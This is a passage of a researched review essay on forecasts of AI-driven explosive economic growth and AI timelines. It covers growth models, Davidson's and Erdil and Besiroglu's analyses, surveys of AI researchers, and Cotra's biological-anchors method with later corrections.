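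A less obvious obstacle to growth is that faster innovation can make each new product less profitable. Suppose that each innovation has one step that AI can do and another that only people can do. If AI makes innovations arrive faster, each new product has less time to earn money before a better one replaces it, so companies have less reason to pay for the human step. In the extreme case, they stop paying and growth ends. This result disappears if AI can do both steps. The extreme case is also less likely because companies would have less reason to pay for the AI if nobody was going to do the human step.

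### What the models assume

These models show what would follow if machines could do every essential task. Aghion and colleagues did not estimate how likely that is, and they note that whether AI can ever match human intelligence is widely debated. Their models also keep the list of tasks fixed, whereas the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had suggested that people may invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. In that case, the automated share of tasks might never get close to 100 percent.

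The evidence for weak links comes mostly from history. If the elasticity of substitution in research were above one, enough machines could make up for a lack of researchers, and ordinary capital accumulation would have made growth explode without any AI. That has not happened, and the vast improvement in computing since 1943 has not raised growth. This history is a good reason to expect limited effects from machines that do only part of the work, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that could do all of it, since no earlier machine could.

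Direct evidence on automation was limited at the time. The share of income going to capital had risen in many American industries since about 2000, as it would if automation had sped up, but the growing market power of large companies could also explain the rise. Industries that installed more robots between 2004 and 2014 did not show a clearly larger increase in capital's share. Aghion and colleagues said economists lacked "adequate knowledge" of what determines the pace of automation, so the team assumed a pace in each simulation.

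## 2020 to 2023: The argument for growth of 30 percent a year

Aghion and colleagues had shown that growth could explode if machines did every essential task, but they did not say how likely this was. Between 2020 and 2023 several researchers tried to estimate the likelihood. Most of them worked at Open Philanthropy or had funding from it, and they were more open to the idea than most economists.

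In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the modern rate. The report gives examples of what this would mean. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 about 3.5 billion people had smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years.

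### Researchers that can be copied

The number of human researchers has risen many times over in the past century without speeding up growth, so the argument needs a reason why AI researchers would be different. Karnofsky gave several in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, as one or more AI systems that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He expected it to develop gradually, with developers perhaps training some systems to write papers, others to check papers for errors or design factories, and others to manage the rest.

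Because software is cheap to copy, developers could fill a laboratory with copies of their best AI researcher, whereas employers have to recruit people of varying ability. Developers could also make a thousand temporary copies, have each try a different approach to a problem, and keep only the results. Some copies could work much faster than a person.

The copies could also pay for more copies, since their inventions would make computing cheaper and create wealth to spend on more of it. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) point out in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the number of AI chips can double in a year. Karnofsky thought the AI of 2021 had not started this loop because it could not do everything needed to have new ideas and make its own copies cheaper.

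The first generation of AI researchers could be very large, because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. In 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number of copies is

training operations / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

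If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, a copy uses about 3.15 × 10^21 operations in a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds). The amount of computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year.

| Operations used in training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
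| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | 32,000 |

The training figures are only illustrations. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu use a best guess of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain and a high estimate of 10^16, but nobody knows whether an AI system would need more or less. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a more modest estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Denain and colleagues calculated in 2025 that OpenAI already had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks.

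Running many copies of an AI researcher may not be the best use of the available computing power, because AI research also needs it for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments are what limit the pace of AI research. If an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a laboratory should run no copies and use all its computing power for experiments. The objection is weaker in fields such as chemistry, where experiments do not compete with the copies for computers, but laboratory work in those fields can itself be slow.

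### Twelve thousand years of output

The loop between inventions and inventors was Kremer's explanation for accelerating growth in the past, and he tested it on population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for the same acceleration in output. He assembled estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, over which time it rose from 1.6 billion dollars to 73.6 trillion, in 1990 prices. Leaving out some details, his model is

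growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is gross world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If it is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Each doubling of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by 46 percent.

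He added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Growth explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. The real record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model fits the long run well. Simulations starting from 2019 give a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

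Output cannot be infinite, and the model's date is doubtful even as a guide to when growth might speed up. Without the random shocks, the time left before the explosion is 1/(*B* × the current growth rate). At 3 percent growth that is 61 years, which puts the explosion around 2080. For the explosion to come in 2047, the economy would need to have been growing at about 6.5 percent in 2019. Davidson notes in his full report for Coefficient Giving that models of this kind imply current growth of about 7 percent. When he adjusted the model to match the actual rate of the past twenty years, the predicted date of explosive growth was about forty years later.

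The model also fits the modern period less well than it fits history as a whole. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output was also higher than expected in 1870 and 1913, and growth has been slower than expected since 1990. The oldest output figures, like Hanson's, are really population estimates. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplied an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of 400 dollars.

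Roodman's theoretical work does not depend on those figures. He considered an economy whose four inputs are workers, machines, skills and technology. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. In each generation, investment increases each input by an amount equal to output. The table extends his example by one generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never changes.

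| Generation | Amount of each input | Output | Output if technology stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation. When technology also improves, output rises 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold, because better technology makes the other inputs more productive and the extra output is used to increase every input, including technology. Roodman found that models like this almost never produce steady growth unless the modeller assumes it, usually by fixing the growth of technology or population in advance.

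Roodman also doubted that population explains steady modern growth. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent a year. The last two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. When he added exhaustible natural resources to his model, its explosive growth turned into a collapse. He concluded broadly that the future is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of any new acceleration.

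### Two stories about the century

Roodman's model assumes that more output leads to more people, which has not been true in rich countries since about 1880. Davidson concluded that the model's forecast should be trusted only if AI can take the place of the additional people it assumes. In his report, he examined whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year by 2100.

He compared two ways of extending the past. In the "standard story", output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years and will keep growing at that rate or slow down. In the "explosive growth story", growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, so it could reach 30 percent within decades. He trusted the standard story more for the near future because its data are more recent and much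 better, but gave the explosive story more weight for later dates.

In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90 percent sure that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1 percent. The survey gave them growth rates for the twentieth century but no information about how growth had sped up in earlier centuries or about AI. They rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10.

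Davidson offered three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously:

- **History.** Growth accelerated for as long as new ideas led to more people. If new ideas led to more AI systems instead, it should accelerate again.
- **Standard growth models.** Giving the world's workers a billion good laptops would raise output, but after ten billion, another billion would add little because nobody would be free to use them. AI systems that could do any work a person can do with a laptop would remove that limit. Models designed to explain growth since 1900 often predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers this well.
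- **Ignorance.** Growth has sped up greatly in the past, and economists do not agree on why. Someone who distrusts all the models therefore has little reason to rule out another acceleration.

The argument from history is the most open to dispute. Many economists think growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson accepted that it might have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE. The data are too poor to settle the matter. The argument from growth models does not depend on ancient data, but it assumes AI that can replace people in nearly all work, including research, starting companies and running factories. The argument from ignorance requires neither the ancient data nor that assumption, but it is only a reason to avoid extreme confidence and does not give a particular probability.

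Davidson thought the standard account needed changing too. He was about 75 percent confident that Jones's 1995 theory, in which steady growth depends on an ever-growing number of researchers, best explained modern growth. Population growth is slowing, so without advanced AI he expected economic growth to slow as well. He thought there was at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every fifty years.

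If a growth explosion were close, some industry should already show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests on American data up to 2014, using measures including wages, productivity and capital's share of income. Five counted against an approaching explosion, and two suggested that one was approaching so slowly that it would arrive only around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth by about 2040, but thought it showed little about the rest of the century, because new technologies can take decades to affect such figures.

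He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that explosive growth would then follow at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives more than 10 percent. Elsewhere in the report he put the overall chance at about 30 percent, which would require both chances to be higher, for example 60 and 50 percent.

### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review the report. One was Benjamin Jones, who had written the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones. He praised the report's clarity and balance, but thought growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely.

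He distrusted the comparison with past tenfold rises because the size of the rise depends on the starting point, which nobody knows well. If growth in ancient times was 0.03 percent, it has since risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning one could predict growth of 300 percent. If it was zero, the rise is infinite. The record firmly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answered with two imaginary economists in 1600, debating whether growth could reach 3 percent. The one who allowed for another tenfold rise, rather than only another 0.3 points, would have been right. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses 30 percent as unprecedented, but one correct prediction does not make ratios a reliable way to forecast growth.

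Jones also asked what such growth would involve. After 25 years at 30 percent, people would be about 700 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation. Companies would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and the owners and workers who lost out would resist. Davidson replied that growth need not depend on so many new inventions at first. If everyone in the world could consume as much as people who spend a million dollars a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent. Jones objected that this was a different argument. Problems such as corruption and conflict have kept poor countries from using existing technology, and Davidson had not explained how AI would solve these problems.

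Jones's main concern was weak links, the tasks that limit growth even when others speed up. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming now accounts for only a couple of percent of the American economy. Self-driving cars would free people from driving, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster. If AI researchers needed a bigger particle collider to test their theories, they would have to wait years for it.

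The two disagreed about how much such limits matter. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks at no cost, income would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson thought it would quadruple. Jones's answer implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.37, while Davidson assumed two thirds, which he thought was a standard value. Neither had a direct measurement of this elasticity for an economy full of capable AI.

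Jones and Davidson disagreed less about how long such growth could last. Jones found a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply income about 250 billion times. Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely. He thought one region allowing full automation would be enough to overcome political resistance, since other regions would copy it or fall behind.

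### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, went further than Davidson in putting numbers on the objections. They began by strengthening the case for explosive growth. In the models of 2017, if people still produced the goods, ideas got harder to find quickly enough to prevent an explosion, going by the whole-economy estimate. This is much less of an obstacle if AI produces the goods as well, because extra output can then go into both research and production. Using the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, they found that growth accelerates as long as doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, raises output by at least 60 percent. Doubling everything in an economy should raise output by roughly 100 percent, well above that threshold.

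They also found that AI workers could cause explosive growth without any improvement in technology, if the workers were cheap enough. At the best guess for the brain's computing power, the chips and electricity for one AI worker would cost about 15,000 dollars, and growth would exceed 30 percent if people invested at least a fifth of output. At the high estimate, a worker would cost 150,000 dollars and people would have to invest all of their output. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, the higher cost would fall to the lower one in a little over eight years. These costs do not include robots. All the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million such workers.

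For each of nine objections, they judged how likely it was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do nearly all work.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33 percent |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33 percent |
| Automation is slow | 10–33 percent |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33 percent |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33 percent |
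| Research is harder than expected | 1–10 percent |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10 percent |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10 percent |
| Physical laws limit output | 1–10 percent |

Governments could slow this growth by limiting large training runs, requiring people to supervise AI in hospitals and courts, or stopping companies from training on copyrighted material. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such rules would be hard to keep in force for decades, because the rewards for breaking them would be enormous and better software would make training cheaper. They pointed out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers got around both bans. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it at home, so the case shows less about whether governments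 could restrain a technology they feared.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the Earth has enough energy and land for output to grow about a hundredfold, even with no gains in efficiency. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. At 30 percent a year, hundredfold growth would take less than 18 years, so these limits would allow explosive growth only for a short time. Building power stations and factories fast enough may be harder than finding the energy and land. China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent at its fastest, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI could help to double that top rate to 30 percent.

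They considered slow automation one of the more compelling objections. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12 percent a year. This could happen if some work, such as the physical work done by robots, needed vastly more computing power than the rest. They thought 30 to 40 years was the slowest plausible pace, which would give average growth of 26 to 36 percent a year. Automating the last tasks would also remove the last bottlenecks, so much of the growth would come near the end.

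In 2023 language models often invented references to papers that did not exist. If such faults persisted, people would have to check AI's work, and companies might leave important decisions to people for fear of losing control. Erdil and Besiroglu accepted that this could block explosive growth if it left a quarter of all tasks to people and tasks were very poor substitutes for one another. They thought both conditions pessimistic.

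Ideas may become harder to find even faster than Bloom and colleagues estimated. This would weaken the feedback loop between AI and invention, but cheap AI workers could still make the economy grow explosively for a time by becoming very numerous.

**Human preference.** Chess programs beat every grandmaster, yet people still pay to watch human players, and may also prefer human teachers and therapists. If people insisted on human workers for a quarter of all tasks, and an elasticity of substitution of one third made it hard to replace those tasks with others, automating everything else would still multiply output by about eight. Growth would be explosive if this happened within eight years, but only 11 percent a year if it took twenty. With 5 to 10 percent of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7, which they considered more realistic, output would rise by a factor of thousands. They compared this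 with growth since the Industrial Revolution, but Roodman's figures show only a hundredfold rise since 1820.

The speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics must eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that Earth could physically support enough computing to run 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million for every person alive. They could not think of any fundamental limit that would matter this century.

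They answered the other two objections more briefly. Electricity and computers did not accelerate growth, but neither could replace workers in general. Statistics might understate growth for a while, but the change would be just as real.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought none of the nine objections was decisive, but several moderate risks can add up to a large one. If the objections were independent, taking the lowest probability in the range for each would leave a 57 percent chance that none of them prevented explosive growth, and taking the highest would leave only 9 percent. They argued that the risks were not independent. If AI proved very good at solving problems, it would probably get around several obstacles at once, and if tasks turned out to be easier to substitute than expected, several objections would weaken together. They judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not",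 which they defined as 33 to 66 percent, if AI could do most or all work. They called any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low, but warned against high confidence either way, because the models have never been tested on an economy in which machines can replace people.

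## 2017 to 2023: Forecasting the date from computing power and expert surveys

Models of explosive growth start from AI that can do most or all work, so they need a separate estimate of when such AI might arrive. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers tried to estimate this in two ways. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led three surveys of people who publish AI research. Ajeya Cotra, of Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation advanced AI would need and when a developer could afford it.

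### Three surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied (21 percent). The team repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 replies (17 percent). In October 2023 it widened the list to six conferences and journals, offered each respondent 50 dollars, and received 2,778 replies (15 percent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 results. A fuller version published under the same title in 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also covers the 2022 survey.

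The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", a phrase Müller and Bostrom had used for a machine that matches a typical person in most professions. Grace's stricter definition requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2023 survey asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It also asked them to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

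Other respondents estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The table shows the years in which the average curve reaches 10 and 50 percent.

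| Survey | Every task, 10 percent | Every task, 50 percent | Every occupation, 10 percent | Every occupation, 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The team found little sign that people with strong opinions about advanced AI were more likely to reply. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when it would arrive. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about a third less likely to reply, but neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected the dates respondents gave. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that put the 50 percent date for human-level machine intelligence at 2060, almost the same as Grace's surveys of 2016 and 2022.

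Where respondents had studied made more difference. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia put the 50 percent date 30 years away, while those with North American degrees put it 74 years away. In 2023 the Asian group's date was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Better forecasting skill is unlikely to explain the gap, so a good part of each answer probably reflects general outlook rather than knowledge of AI.

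### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, the date by which experts gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The gap was even larger in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

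Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about occupations drew later dates than the question about tasks, but the two differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. People asked about occupations first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the fields closest to their own work. The 2024 version adds that people may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

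The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that the two dates together would mean machines did everything better than people, including AI research, and yet some job took two more generations to automate. He suspected that respondents were assuming life would stay normal.

The 10 percent dates are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037 in the 2023 survey. For both questions in all three surveys, the 10 percent date was no more than 28 years away. The argument for preparing early needs only a non-negligible chance within a few decades, and the surveys support this even on the question that produced the late dates. But a confident minority can be enough to bring an average curve to 10 percent. If one respondent in eight were certain that the machines would arrive within ten years and the others ruled it out, the average chance would be 12.5 percent.

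### A year or a probability

The team asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines would beat people at every task. It asked the other half for the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so they should agree. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

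So one group thought the machines were more likely than not to exist by 2043, and the other thought they probably would not. The team found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. It weighted the two groups equally because forecasting research does not clearly show which way of asking is more accurate. The 2047 date in the table is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057, and few respondents may have held exactly that view.

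### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50 percent date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. In the previous six years, the date for tasks had moved by only one year. The different mix of conferences can't explain the change, since people from the two original conferences answered much like the rest in 2023. The framing effect can't fully explain it either, because even the framing that gave the later date in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined answer in 2022.

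The obvious cause of the change is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. It is reasonable to revise a forecast after a surprise, but the size of this revision shows that the 2022 date was uncertain by well over a decade. The narrow error band around the published curves measures how precisely the team knew researchers' average opinion, not how close that average was to the truth.

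The same people changed their minds much less about specific achievements. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included 32 of these, and their forecast dates moved earlier by only one year on average, with 11 moving later. If AI was 13 years closer to doing everything, one would expect it to be more than a year closer to those achievements.

The forecasts for mathematics moved much further over a longer period. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take 43 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals. By 2023 they expected this to take 22 years, and they expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, by 2050. Some other forecasts proved too early. In 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 they still thought this was some years away. Asterisk's *Through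 a Glass Darkly*, which graded a set of these forecasts, warns that it is hard to say exactly when AI first achieved something.

The surveys also covered the scale of change. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of machines beating people at every task, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. When asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make progress more than ten times faster in under five years, 29 percent thought it likely to be right and 47 percent thought it unlikely. Respondents were much more open to such a change than the growth experts Davidson had cited, although faster technological progress is not the same as faster growth in output.

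### Biological anchors

Cotra looked for a forecast that did not depend on asking people for dates. Training a neural network takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, about 10^23 for GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. If one could estimate how many operations transformative AI would need, and how fast developers' computing power was growing, one could work out when they would meet. Cotra (2020) set out the method in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that it might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's view. It has four steps:

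1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that number each year as researchers find more efficient methods.
3. Project how many operations a leading developer could buy each year, given its budget and the price of computing.
4. For each year, add up the probabilities of all the requirements that the developer could meet by then.

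Nobody has built a transformative system, so Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with living things, which she called biological anchors. The main ones were:

- **A human lifetime.** If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years, only ten times as many as GPT-3 needed. This is probably too low, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.
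- **The size of the brain.** A neural network as large as a brain would need a certain amount of data, which one can estimate from experiments on smaller networks. The result depends heavily on the length of the tasks it has to practise. Attempting a task that takes a person a second is cheap, but attempting one that takes months is not.
- **Evolution.** The nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived did roughly 10^41 operations on the way to producing the human brain. This is probably too high, because people can search for good designs more deliberately than evolution does.

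Ajeya Cotra spread 90 percent of the probability across her biological anchors, which are estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. She kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all of the estimates were much too low.

For the second step, Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that reaching a given accuracy in image recognition took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two and a half years, because researchers could work directly on improving image recognition scores but could not yet test methods on a transformative system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this step than on any other part of the model.

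For the third, she estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that the number would double every two and a half years. At the 2020 price, 10^23 operations cost a million dollars. Transformative AI that needed 10^35 would have cost 10^18 dollars, about ten thousand times the world's yearly output, so it was out of reach in 2020. But computing was getting cheaper, methods more efficient and budgets larger.

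### A worked case

The calculation is easier if better methods count as extra computing power. If computing power grows 2.8-fold in a year and methods become 1.3 times as efficient, a developer can do about 3.6 times as much as the year before. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 3.6-fold as the yearly growth that Cotra's assumptions implied.

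Suppose that transformative AI needs 10^35 operations with the methods of 2020, which is twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the number of years is

log(10^12) / log(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6

so a developer could train it in about 2042. The table repeats this for other requirements and adds an invented probability for each. The last column uses a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, which turned out to be closer to the truth.

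| Operations needed | Probability | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Chance by that year | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 15 percent | 2031 | 15 percent | 2026 |
| 10^32 | 25 percent | 2036 | 40 percent | 2029 |
| 10^35 | 30 percent | 2042 | 70 percent | 2032 |
| 10^41 | 20 percent | 2052 | 90 percent | 2037 |
| More than any anchor | 10 percent | – | – | – |

The median in this example is 2042. Cotra's median was later, partly because she expected spending to grow quickly for a while and then more slowly, since no company can increase its budget severalfold every year for decades.

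In this example, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years, while an error in the growth rate builds up every year. At 3.6-fold annual growth, all the anchors from a human lifetime to the whole of evolution fall within about thirty years of one another, so the conclusion that transformative AI could come within a generation depends more on the growth continuing than on which anchor is right.

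### From 2050 to 2040

Cotra's best guess in 2020 gave a median of 2050. She also ran the model with deliberately cautious or aggressive assumptions, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the results. The last two rows show her personal view, which also took other evidence into account.

| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative assumptions | 2 percent | 2090 | 60 percent |
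| Best guess | 18 percent | 2050 | 80 percent |
| Aggressive assumptions | 45 percent | 2040 | 90 percent |
| Cotra's own view, 2020 | about 15 percent | about 2050 | – |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | about 35 percent | about 2040 | – |

She had chosen 2036 to check Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10 percent chance by that year. Her best guess supported his estimate, but her conservative assumptions did not.

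Two years later, Cotra explained her change of view in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The most important reason was that she no longer thought the first transformative system had to do nearly all of a scientist's work, because automating most AI research might be enough. If people would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, AI systems that did the research ten times faster would need one. She thought such a system might be cheaper to train, because it could practise on short programming tasks. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, and deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled.

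She called the new numbers volatile and described pressures on her judgement in both directions. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and in two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late but rarely that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have thought them too early. She also suspected that wanting to look consistent was making her change her mind too slowly. She thought the most robust conclusion was that a radical upheaval could come soon enough to matter to ordinary planning, whatever the exact date.

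### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky rejected the approach. He thought the amount of computation in a brain was a poor guide to how much an artificial system would need, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Someone in 1900 could not have predicted the aeroplane by working out when existing methods would become affordable. Yudkowsky thought AI would come before 2050 even if current methods were not enough, because people would be looking hard for better ones.

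A dispute in 2022 supports his doubts about the brain comparison. The Chinchilla study showed that developers could get better language models from the same computing power by training smaller models on more data. Cotra took this as a reason to expect transformative AI slightly later, because her method set the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and the study implied that a network of that size needed more data. Readers objected that a discovery that makes training more efficient cannot be a reason for delay. Her inference holds only if the brain's size determines the size of the network.

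Alexander defended Cotra's forecast by arguing that the choice of anchor hardly matters. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and a forecast that used only a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours or days would have given almost the same date. He also thought that the decisive new method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra relied on. He conceded that Yudkowsky's reasoning for a date before 2050 looked sound.

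This defends the forecast well but the anchors less well, because it implies that the forecast depended mostly on the trends. The blogger Nostalgebraist had made that complaint early on, calling the model a wrapper for the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noted in passing that Cotra's figure for better methods rested on a single paper about image recognition. Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach to the competing anchors, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

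Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used a single value instead of a range for how fast methods improve. The medians of the cautious and aggressive versions are fifty years apart, which shows how much the assumptions matter. But Cotra's main forecast still gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. The model also left out outside events that might stop AI research. If governments restricted large training runs, as they have restricted nuclear technology, every date would move later.

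### The projections against the record

The inputs to Cotra's model are easier to check than its conclusion. In 2025 John Crox compared her projections and Davidson's with measurements by Epoch AI, and Alexander used Crox's figures. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research.

| Yearly growth | Projected | Measured | Projected over five years | Measured over five years |
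|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | about 170-fold | about 600-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | about 4-fold | about 240-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | about 600-fold | about 140,000-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close in forecasting how much companies' spending would grow and how much the price of computing would fall, before the huge data centres of the mid-2020s existed. They did not account for companies also running training for longer, which explains some of the gap between forecast and actual computing power.

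Most of the error came from the estimate of how quickly methods become more efficient, the step Cotra had spent the least time on. The study she used measured progress on image recognition at a level that was already easy by 2019. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, and developers of leading AI systems work on hard tasks. A three-fold improvement each year halves the operations needed about every eight months, whereas she had estimated two and a half years. In 2022, a reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had pointed to newer data that suggested a halving every year.

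When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Correcting the efficiency of methods alone would have accounted for most of that change. In the worked case, that correction moves the date for 10^35 operations from 2042 to 2033.

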